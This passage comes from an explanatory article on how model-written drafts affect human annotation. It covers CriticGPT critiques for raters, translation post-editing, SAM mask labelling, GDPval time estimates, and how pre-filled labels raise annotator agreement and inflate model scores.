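where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique has two passages and a score of 1.0, and another has five passages and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1 the short one wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with λ = 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. OpenAI could therefore choose how to trade coverage against false claims without retraining the critic. In its standard setting, critiques had about four quoted passages. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training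 data, because finding out would have meant running a separate data collection for each one.

### A critique already in the answer box

For the main experiment, OpenAI hired contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult manuals. The median critique took them about fifty minutes to write. In the assisted condition, the contractor's answer box already contained CriticGPT's critique, which makes this a case of post-editing. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

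Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On bugs that an earlier rater had caught in ChatGPT's answers, they preferred the assisted contractors' critiques over those of unassisted contractors in 60.4% of comparisons. For CriticGPT's unedited critiques, the figure was 62.8%. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so there is no clear sign that about an hour of a programmer's work made contractors more likely to prefer the model's critiques.

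The contractors made the model's critiques more accurate. They removed many false claims but rarely pointed out a bug that the model had missed. The assisted critiques were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and about as comprehensive as the model's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model's critiques, but more than those people wrote alone. McAleese and colleagues could also change the model's coverage by adjusting the search, but the model did not match the teams' combination of coverage and accuracy at any setting.

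OpenAI claimed in its public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is how often another trainer preferred the assisted critique, and it doesn't measure bugs caught or the accuracy of ratings. OpenAI also acknowledged there that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing an invented bug, but did not report how often.

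The experiments used two sets of code. The first contained bugs that contractors had inserted, which were severe and hard to find but unlike the errors that models usually make. The second contained natural errors that a rater had already caught, so people can find them unaided. Raters most need help with natural errors that people miss, which neither set contained. OpenAI looked for these by going back to answers in which a rater had found nothing wrong.

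### The answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI had a version of CriticGPT without the search write critiques of a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless." Most of the tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critique claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

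Some or all of the 18-point gap may come from which answers were reviewed rather than from the critiques. The contractors with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and nothing in the description suggests that the replication was limited to those answers. If CriticGPT is any good at picking out flawed answers, flagged answers will contain more flaws than "flawless" answers in general, whether or not the reviewer sees a critique. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 "flawless" answers, a second reader might mark down 60, or 6%. If CriticGPT flagged 200 of the 1,000, including 48 of those 60, reviewers who never saw a critique would mark down 24% of the flagged answers, and the choice of answers would produce the whole gap.

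Anchoring could also explain part of the difference between assisted and unassisted reviewers. The contractor read about a specific claimed error and had to decide whether it was serious enough to lower the rating. Some of these claims were probably wrong but convincing, especially on tasks other than coding, where the critic had no training. A reviewer without a critique might reasonably find nothing.

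OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by hiding the critique from reviewers of a random half of the flagged answers. Any difference between the two halves would then come from seeing the critique. But reviewers who saw it might have found more real problems or accepted more false ones, and telling which would require establishing which answers were really flawed. The claim in the paper's abstract that CriticGPT identified "hundreds of errors" depends on the judgment of contractors who had read its critiques.

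The experiment is still useful to a developer who wants to clean up a dataset. She can send flagged answers to a second reviewer whether the rate is high because of good selection or persuasive critiques, as long as the second review is reliable. McAleese and colleagues also found that starting with the tasks whose critiques the reward model scored highest turned up more problems and fewer invented ones.

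### From critiques to ratings

Better critiques improve preference data only if raters who use them choose the better answer more often. Saunders and colleagues initially studied this question but abandoned it. They had labelers compare two summaries with and without critiques, and treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly. Critiques written by the model gave improvements too small to distinguish from noise, although labelers got faster.

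The benchmark was also biased against critiques. If a critique reveals a flaw that all five unassisted people missed, a rater who takes it into account disagrees with them and counts as wrong. So the test might have missed a real benefit.

McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using difficult programming puzzles that come with tests. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to say which was correct. They saw a critique of each solution but could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect the puzzles were too hard for the critic, since they had to sample many solutions to find a correct one, while the critic got a single attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search.

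These results are two and four years old and come from critics much weaker than current models. A stronger critic might well find the bug in a puzzle solution, and McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more informative as critics improved. But the gains in the earlier experiments were in the number of faults people listed and the quality of the written critiques. A list of real but minor faults in both answers may lower both ratings without changing their order.

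McAleese and colleagues also had no direct evidence about whether critiques lead to a better trained model. They write that the ideal evaluation would compare a model trained on ratings made with critiques to one trained on ratings made without them. That was too expensive, so they assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the resulting data will train a better model. They note that this might be false because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent biases in the labels could make training worse.

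Consistent rating errors do more harm than random ones. If some raters carelessly overlook a bug, the many other ratings in the reward model's training data largely cancel out their mistakes. If a critic regularly objects to something harmless and raters regularly accept the objection, the errors all point in one direction and more data reinforces them. For instance, raters who accepted CriticGPT's objection to opening files only for reading would mark down good code, and a reward model trained on many such ratings would reward needless changes. CriticGPT also started from the same pretrained model as ChatGPT, so they may share blind spots. Raters who rely on CriticGPT's list would then tend to miss the errors that ChatGPT is worst at avoiding.

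### Where people look

A critique can also change where a reviewer searches. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. For each review, the developer either worked alone, started from a review written by ChatGPT, or started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as a machine-written review.

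On average, developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. Those given a review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, while those working alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more low-severity issues than those working alone, but no more high-severity ones. Even the complete review didn't save them time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Developers with a review were also no more confident in the result.

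ChatGPT's review could have led developers to miss planted problems, because a developer who focuses on the lines it flags is less likely to find a bug elsewhere. The complete review did not carry this risk, since it listed every planted problem. Developers with ChatGPT's review found about as many serious problems as the others, so any problems missed this way did not outweigh the review's help. The sample was small, and the programs ran from 75 to 528 lines. In a longer program, a review would probably cover a smaller part of the code, and a reviewer who followed it would leave more unread.

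### Suggestions, arguments and misleading advice

Several newer experiments test other kinds of help, such as the fact-checking assistant in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They provide only indirect evidence about critiques, because raters can copy a recommended answer more easily than a list of faults.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions with two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right, and they knew it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made people more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching the web, and one group also received the model's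 guidance on how to check them. Both groups were more confident in the answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also argue that people assisted by a model should do better than they would by accepting all of its answers. They cite a meta-analysis that found human-AI teams often fail to do so. They also looked again at earlier experiments in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, assisted people were less likely to be right if they talked with the model for more than one turn. Much of the success could have come from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer otherwise. A rater who did the same with critiques would be more accurate than the critic only where she already knew the right answer.

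In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), deliberately misleading advice lowered the share of correct decisions from 51.2% to 34.0% in an art task for non-experts, and from 51.0% to 43.9% in a dermatology task for professionals. In the art task, people who did better under misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct, which suggests that some of them resisted the misleading advice by distrusting all advice. The advice was a recommendation, whereas a false point in a critique gives the rater a specific claim to check. Whether that makes the point easier to reject or more persuasive probably depends on how well the rater can check it.

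Ordinary errors seem less dangerous when the model is strong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, though they sometimes followed an incorrect recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. They gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following incorrect ones. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, so reviewers had good reason to follow it.

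The kind of task may matter as much as the model's accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 study, qualitatively analyzes how people used a model's two suggested answers. On tedious questions that a careful person could answer alone, people seemed to use even wrong suggestions as a shortcut in place of careful reasoning. But when the task was to spot deceptive behavior, a warning from the model led people to re-examine behavior they would have dismissed as harmless and judge it correctly. A critique can have either effect, depending on whether the rater treats its points as conclusions or as reasons to reread the answer.

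A shared critique can raise agreement among raters, just as a shared draft can. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same model-written critique to rate a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the assisted scores show much less disagreement. With four raters on each side and apparently a single paper, this difference could easily be chance. If one original reviewer had spotted a serious problem that the critique left out, the assisted ratings would not have reflected it.

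### Which comments are worth showing?

When OpenAI introduced CriticGPT in June 2024, the company was starting to build similar models into its labeling process. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025), OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe CriticGPT as a model for simpler tasks that "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They present a newer reviewer for engineers' code that can read the whole code base and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given only a short answer. They do not discuss whether raters ever used CriticGPT to label data.

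It also makes fewer comments. Trębacz and colleagues accept that it will miss some bugs, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the time a correct comment saves, V is the time it takes to check the comment, and F is the additional time a false alarm wastes. Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth showing if it is at least about 21% likely to be correct. A style comment that saves two minutes isn't worth five minutes of checking, even if it is certain to be correct.

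F should be larger for raters, because a false claim that a rater accepts ends up in the training data. If F were equal to 100 minutes of work in this example, a comment would need to be at least about 66% likely to be correct. So a critique for raters should probably be shorter than one for people who only want to find every bug. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, accept false alarms in the automated checks used in training in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. A rater falls between the two cases, since she has to check every comment herself, but any bug she misses also ends up in the data.

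Authors change their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. This shows that the comments are often useful, although some authors may change code in response to a wrong comment. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Similarly, a rater could treat a critique that reports no serious faults as a guarantee that the answer is sound.

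## How much time does correcting a draft save?

A draft saves time only if the annotator can check it and repair its faults faster than she could produce the item herself. Let r be the time she needs to read and check a draft, a the share of drafts she accepts unchanged, f the average time she needs to correct one of the others, and w the time she needs to produce an item from scratch. Post-editing is faster when

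r + (1 − a)f < w

She spends r on every item, because she can't tell which drafts are good until she has checked them.

In two invented cases, an annotator needs 20 minutes to write an answer from scratch. In the first, the drafts are easy to check. She reads each one in 4 minutes, accepts half of them and spends 14 minutes correcting each of the rest. The average is 4 + 0.5 × 14 = 11 minutes, so she saves 9 minutes per answer. In the second, the drafts cite sources that she has to look up, so she needs 10 minutes to check each one. She accepts one in five and spends 16 minutes correcting each of the rest. The average is 10 + 0.8 × 16 = 22.8 minutes, so she takes almost 3 minutes longer per answer than if she wrote from scratch.

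Solving the inequality for a shows that she saves time if the share of drafts she accepts is greater than 1 − (w − r)/f. This threshold is 37.5% for the second set. For the first set it is below zero, so she would save time even if she had to correct every draft (4 + 14 = 18 minutes). She can work at most w/r times as fast as without drafts, because she has to check even perfect ones. That limit is five times as fast with the first set and twice as fast with the second.

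### Translation

Translators have measured post-editing for longer than anyone else, with mixed results. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) describes an experiment from 1989–90 in which post-editing took 7% less time than translating on paper but 20% more on a computer screen. Adobe later reported savings of 22–51% and Autodesk 74%, but neither tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

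Green and colleagues ran a more careful test, hiring 16 translators for each of three target languages (Arabic, French and German) through oDesk, a freelance marketplace. Each translated 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. For one block of sentences, the text box already contained Google Translate's version, which the translator could submit, change or delete, and for the other block it was empty. The researchers randomly assigned sentences to the two conditions, and their statistical models accounted for differences between translators and between sentences.

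Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, also ranked the post-edited translations higher, so the translators did not gain speed by accepting worse work. The article reports significance levels and charts, but readers have to consult its accompanying data for the size of the effect. It also reports that six of the 16 German translators were faster without drafts, although the chart beside that remark plots quality, not speed.

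Translators typed less when they had a draft. They paused less often but for longer, and pauses took up a larger share of their total time, which suggests that reading and deciding had become the main part of the work.

By 2025, post-editing was so common that *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional translators, did not include translation from scratch. It tested whether highlighting likely errors makes a draft quicker to correct. Twenty-four translators corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights from a model trained to find errors, highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, or highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The last kind stood in for a near-perfect error detector.

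None of the highlights made editors consistently faster. Differences between translators mattered more than the highlights. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it accounted for the translator and the passage, and 41% when it did not. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights took up to twice as long with them as without them on biomedical texts, but the same share were up to three times faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix a highlighted style error at once. The biomedical comparison is based on little text, because the later round without highlights included only 257 words from biomedical texts.

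The highlights did help translators find errors. The researchers had planted 13 serious ones, for instance by removing a "no" from a medical finding, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Most of these translators still said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would have missed, and several called the highlights distracting.

### Marking errors in a translation

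Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested drafts on a task closer to rating a model's answers. An annotator reads a sentence and its translation, marks each error as minor or major, and scores the translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, GPT-4 marks errors first, and the annotator removes, adds or changes marks and then sets the score herself. The researchers hired 21 professional translators for this version and compared their work with unassisted annotation of the same English–German translations.

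The paper's main result is that time per marked error fell by more than half, from 71 to 31 seconds. But time per segment, a passage of 18 words on average, fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The assisted annotations contained 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 in the unassisted ones and 1.51 marked by GPT-4 alone. (Dividing the averages would give about 129 seconds per error for unassisted work, so the paper must have calculated the 71 seconds differently.) If a developer wants a detailed list of errors and most of GPT-4's marks are right, she gets over three times as many errors in slightly less time. If she wants only a score for each translation, she saves about 10% of the time.

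Skipping the items in which the model finds no errors would save more. GPT-4 marked no errors in about 24% of segments, and the annotators added none in almost nine out of ten of these. When the researchers gave every segment that GPT-4 had left unmarked a perfect score, without using the annotators' work, the ranking of the translation systems changed for only one pair. Skipping these segments would cut the annotation budget by almost a quarter, but nobody would check them for errors that GPT-4 had missed.

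Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether annotators were simply approving GPT-4's marks. Annotators removed, kept and added marks at the same rate throughout the task, so they did not become more passive. The researchers also planted 12 garbled translations per 100 segments, one of which ended a sentence about a postponed meeting with "squirrels are never". GPT-4's marks did not cover the garbled part. Assisted annotators marked it in 71% of cases and unassisted annotators in 56%, but assisted annotators scored the garbled version below the original less often (76% of cases, against 86%). Assisted annotators accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document just before a garbled one and 73% in the document just after, so an obvious miss by GPT-4 made them more careful.

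Zouhar and colleagues conclude that annotators did not over-rely on GPT-4, but their evidence is mixed. Garbled words are much easier to notice than a fluent mistranslation. A translation system built on GPT-4 also ranked first, both in the assisted evaluation and by GPT-4's own marks. They acknowledge a bias towards systems that share a model with the drafts, and suggest using two different models to draft the error marks.

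### Images

The largest reported savings come from drawing masks, which mark exactly which pixels of an image belong to an object. Meta trained its Segment Anything Model (SAM) using a "data engine", a loop in which a model drafts masks, people correct them, and the corrections train a better model (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, *Segment Anything*, 2023).

In the first stage of labeling data for Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), annotators clicked on an object, SAM drew a mask, and they refined it with a digital brush and eraser. Meta retrained the model six times during this stage, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. The paper "Segment Anything" notes that 14 seconds is 6.5 times faster than mask annotation for COCO, an older image dataset, but the two projects used different annotators and tools. Meta also encouraged its annotators to move on to the next image once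 a mask took more than 30 seconds, which would have kept some of the hardest objects out of the average.

In the second stage, the images arrived with the model's most confident masks already filled in, and annotators added the objects it had missed. Average time went back up to 34 seconds per mask because the model had already masked the easy objects, leaving the hard ones for annotators. Time per item is therefore a poor measure of progress when the model's output also determines which items people label. In the final stage, the model produced 1.1 billion masks without annotators.

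Video offers larger savings, because an object usually changes little from one frame to the next. *SAM 2* (2024) compares Meta's annotation methods in a controlled experiment. Annotators who used SAM to mask every frame separately needed 37.8 seconds per frame. According to a review, *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024), this fell to 7.4 seconds when a model carried the mask forward from the first frame and people corrected it where necessary. With the full SAM 2 model, it took 4.5 seconds. *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports a similar gain for surgical videos, from 3 masks a minute by hand to 26 with a model.

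The savings are smaller when a model can't reuse its work in this way or the images are hard. For *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), a dataset of kitchen videos, one annotator masked the same 253 objects twice, on different days. She took 50.5 seconds per object by hand and 37.5 with AI tools, at about the same accuracy. Over the project, annotators also learned to process up to twice as many images per hour. Practice can therefore save more time than the tool, and before-and-after figures from a data engine may include both effects. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), model assistance saved about 94% of the time on coffee-leaf images with clear outlines and 33% on chest X-rays.

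With SAM 3, Meta also tried to reduce the time people spend checking. The model finds every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model proposes phrases for an image and another drafts the masks. An annotator first accepts or rejects the masks, then checks whether they cover every matching object. Only images that fail the second check go to someone who corrects them by hand, so most of the human work is quick decisions.

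Meta then used these accept-or-reject decisions to train a language model, Llama 3.2, to do both checks. This roughly doubled throughput compared with human checking. The first phase produced 4.3 million image–phrase pairs, and the second added 122 million. Model checking removes r from the formula for many items, so the ceiling of w/r no longer applies, but no person has looked at those items. The quality of their masks depends on the accuracy of the checking models, which the paper calls "near-human" in one place and equal to or better than human in another. On new kinds of images, the model that checked for missing objects needed more human labels before it worked well.

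### Expert work

The break-even point is harder to reach when checking requires expertise. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimate what would happen if an expert asked a model to do the task, reviewed the result, and did the task herself if it wasn't good enough. Expected time is

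M + R + (1 − p)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the expert's review time, p is the chance that the model's work is better than a human expert's, and H is the time an expert needs from scratch. It is the break-even formula with the model's own time added and with corrections that take as long as starting over. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. If the few minutes the model needs are left out, the expert saves time once p exceeds 109/404, or 27%.

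Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long an expert takes when they keep asking the model until its output is good enough. The table shows how many times faster each approach is than working without a model. A value below 1 means the model slows the expert down.

| Model | Share of tasks where graders preferred the model's work | Try once, then redo | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
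| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than experts, but after counting the time to review its work and redo what wasn't good enough, a single attempt with the model saved far less, making the process 12% faster. Newer models should do better, since their work should need redoing less often. Even if every result were good enough, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one would be at most 3.7 times faster.

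These figures are calculated from averages, and no expert in the study worked this way. Some of the assumptions make the model look worse than it is. An expert would often repair a flawed spreadsheet instead of starting again. R comes from graders who were comparing two or more pieces of work and seeing the task for the first time, so it probably overstates how long someone needs to check one result for a task she knows. The formula also assumes she redoes everything that isn't better than an expert's work. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 results that had lost, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If she redid only those, the same formula would make her more than twice as fast. For training data, she would probably want to fix the acceptable ones too.

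Other assumptions also favor the model. The "keep trying" estimate treats every task as equally likely to succeed, although success rates varied between occupations and were lower for longer tasks. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, which also averages 39%. An expert who never gave up would need about six attempts per task on average, taking around 650 minutes, compared with 404 minutes working alone. To avoid this, she would have to recognize the tasks the model was unlikely to complete and stop early. The estimate also leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that she misses.

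### Why the savings vary

Longer items take longer to write, so there is more time to save, but the model is also less likely to get everything right. If each sentence of a draft had a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a one-sentence draft would be correct 95% of the time and a twenty-sentence draft only 36% of the time. The reviewer would usually have to correct the longer draft, but she could still save time if only one sentence was wrong and she found it.

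The time a draft saves depends more on how long it takes to check, compared with doing the work from scratch, than on the length of the task. An annotator can see at a glance whether a mask fits a leaf that would have taken a minute or more to outline. Checking a pre-filled text label requires reading the text, which is most of the work of labeling it, and in one theme-labeling experiment suggestions saved no time. Similarly, a draft critique from CriticGPT saves a contractor only part of the fifty minutes or so that she needs to write one, because she still has to look for the bugs it missed.

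Extra steps in the interface can cancel the remaining time savings. Suppose that labeling an item from scratch takes 20 seconds, checking a suggested label takes 12, and correcting it takes another 10. An annotator who accepts 90% of suggestions averages 13 seconds per item. If the screen also asks her to confirm her choice and rate her confidence, at 4 seconds each, her average rises to 21 seconds, which is slower than labeling from scratch. Some extra steps are worth keeping, such as the # sign that Berzak and colleagues made reviewers remove before a label counted as approved. Others are unnecessary. In Zouhar and colleagues' interface, annotators had to delete a misplaced error mark and create a new one, even though its exact position didn't affect the score. The researchers suggest telling annotators to leave marks that are roughly in the right place.

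How people are paid affects who benefits from the time saved and how carefully they check drafts. Green and colleagues paid each translator a fixed price of about $52, or 8.5 cents per source word. At a fixed price, a faster translator earns more per hour, and the client saves money only by lowering the price. Paying per item also rewards annotators for approving drafts without reading them closely. With hourly pay, the client gets the saving, but annotators have no financial reason to work faster.

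Correction time can fall because the drafts are better or because the annotator checks them less carefully. Suppose the annotator from the first invented case starts to hurry. She reads each draft in 2 minutes instead of 4 and accepts 80% of them instead of half, although the drafts are no better than before. Her average falls from 11 minutes to 2 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.8, so correcting drafts appears to her employer to be more than four times as fast as writing from scratch. A time saving is credible only when someone has also compared the quality of the results, as Green and colleagues did with their ranked translations.

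## Do pre-filled labels make annotators more accurate or only more alike?

Pre-filled labels make annotators agree more, but may not make the finished labels more accurate. Developers who judge a dataset by how well its annotators agree may therefore think the annotators reached the same judgement independently when they had accepted the same suggestion.

### Five annotators and ten posts

Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question about each of ten posts. Each gets two posts wrong, and no two get the same post wrong, so every post has four right answers and one wrong one. Then the same people label ten similar posts with a model's answers already selected. The model also gets two wrong. All five annotators approve its eight correct answers, and on each of the other two posts, four approve the wrong answer and one corrects it.

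| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one annotator | 80% | 84% |
| How often two annotators agree | 60% | 92% |
| Accuracy of the majority label | 100% | 80% |

The average annotator has become slightly more accurate and agreement has risen sharply, but the majority label is now wrong on two posts out of ten. A majority vote works because people make mistakes on different items, so the others can outvote whoever is wrong. Here, four people accepted the same wrong suggestion and outvoted the fifth, who had corrected it.

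Measures that allow for chance don't solve this. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often the two agree and p_e is how often they would agree if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. If yes and no are equally common, p_e is 0.5, and κ in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.84. Kappa removes agreement by coincidence, but two people who accept the same suggestion do not agree by coincidence.

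### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested labels on a task with few definite answers. They recruited 410 people through Prolific, a site for online studies, and collected more than 7,000 annotations. Participants mainly labeled 200 quotes from group conversations in New York in 2022 about health and vaccination during COVID-19. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as friends and family as a reason to get vaccinated, and annotators chose every theme that applied to a quote. Five people labeled each quote in each version of the task, and nobody worked on more than one version.

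A control group saw only the quotes, while three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked for each quote. One group saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw GPT-4's choices highlighted among the answer options. The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also given, using looser and stricter rules for how many of the five annotators had to agree.

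| Annotators who had to give the label | Overlap with GPT-4, control group | Overlap with GPT-4, groups with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Full consensus was highest, at 38%, in the group with highlighted labels. Those annotators saw the suggestion on the answer itself, whereas the groups with text had to read the tags and apply them to each question. The note about AI made no notable difference to how helpful people found the suggestions. When the researchers repeated the text version with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, the overlap at three of five was 65%, lower than with GPT-4.

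The annotators don't seem to have been rushing. They took 54 seconds per item without suggestions, 66 with highlights, and 78 or 79 with text, though Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would save time. In a smaller test on conversations from Boston, the time rose from 72 seconds to 84. Some or all of the extra time may have gone to rating how helpful the suggestions were for each quote, which only the groups with suggestions had to do. Still, people who spend at least as long on a quote and accept most of the model's labels are probably reading the quote and finding the labels plausible, as many labels are when 20 themes overlap.

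In the New York test, annotators with suggestions also felt more confident and said they understood the task better. To check this, the researchers mixed in quotes with a known answer. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between the groups. But the checks were easy, because the researchers had picked quotes on which at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators agreed. They could detect someone who had stopped reading, but not someone who relied on GPT-4 for the doubtful cases.

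### The model's score rises too

Developers often treat human labels as ground truth, meaning the reference answers against which they score a model. For labels like these themes, a usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

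Suppose a model gives a theme to 10 quotes and the annotators give it to 8, with 4 quotes in common. Against the annotators' labels, the model's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.44. Now suppose annotators who see the model's labels accept four more of them and keep all their own. The reference then has 12 quotes, 8 of them shared with the model, so precision rises to 0.8, recall to 0.67, and F1 to 0.73, even though the model's labels are the same.

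In the New York data, GPT-4's average F1 across the themes was 0.47 against the control group's majority labels, but 0.79 against the majority labels of annotators who had read its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The inflation was largest where the model and the control group had differed most. GPT-4's F1 on the health education theme went from 0.20 to 0.76, while on talk about the post-pandemic future, where it already matched the control group well, it stayed at 0.81. A researcher who saw only the inflated scores might decide that GPT-4 could label the rest of the conversations alone.

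Pre-filled labels also change the conclusions people would draw from a dataset. One theme was for people who based their vaccination decisions on data. The control group used it 4 times in 200 quotes, less than any other personal motivation. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text used it 19 times, tying it with the wish to get back to normal as the second most common motivation. A health department using the assisted labels might plan a campaign around statistics, but it would conclude from the control group's labels that few people in these conversations cared about data.

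We can't be certain that 4 is the better count. In a trial before the experiment, agreement between annotators was low to medium, so another five unassisted people would have produced somewhat different majority labels. GPT-4 may also have applied a theme's definition more consistently than the crowd, or it may have understood the theme differently, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest. Their results do show that much of the apparent match between people and model came from showing people the model's answers.

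Reference labels made with one model's help can also raise other models' scores. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, its F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the control group's labels. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the crowd, so labels that had moved towards GPT-4 would probably raise Llama's score too. Berzak and colleagues measured this effect directly with two parsers. Each parser got between 84% and 85% of words fully right when scored against the other's corrected output, up from about 82% against the analysis that people made without parser help.

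### Do experts resist?

Experts might be harder to sway than crowdworkers, who usually know little about the material. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) worked with four international policy experts analyzing interviews with people who shape AI policy in India. Two experts listed the topics unaided. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and its labels for the transcripts.

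The two unassisted experts found 14 and 21 topics and merged them into a list of 27. The two assisted experts found 14 and 12 and merged them into a list of 12. The assisted experts mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and seldom added new ones. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly in the discussion although it covered only 6% of the material. Another, civil society advocacy, covered 16%, so the topics GPT-4 missed were not all rare.

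Each expert then assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's labels on screen and one without. Average kappa between expert and GPT-4 was 0.44 without the labels and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's precision against the experts' labels rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%. The F1 computed from those averages rises from about 0.50 to 0.75, similar to the rise among crowdworkers.

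The experts differed widely. One expert's kappa with GPT-4 rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, although the second expert worked almost four times as fast with the labels, at 330 words a minute. The second expert may already have judged the interviews much as GPT-4 did, or the two interviews may have differed in difficulty. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the overall difference, but their test counts every paragraph as a separate observation. Because the study had only four experts and four interviews, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies, though it helps that all four experts moved in the same direction.

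The experts worked faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them, while the crowdworkers did not. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why. For example, the crowdworkers' version added a question about helpfulness.

Neither study had anyone judge which labels were better, but Berzak and colleagues did. Their annotators had two months of instruction and five months of practice on the same kind of text. Where the three analyses of a sentence differed, a student who had not worked on that sentence ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. The judges preferred the labels made without a parser in 57–64% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

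Most of the damage to label quality came from mistakes that only one of the parsers made. Judges preferred the human version 74–85% of the time when a reviewer had approved a label that the other parser disagreed with, but only 52–58% of the time when both parsers had given the same label. The comparison somewhat favored the human versions, because one person wrote each of them and another reviewed it, while only one person corrected each parser's output. This may also be why the result differs from the Penn Treebank experiment, in which people who corrected a program's labels did better than people who worked from scratch without a reviewer.

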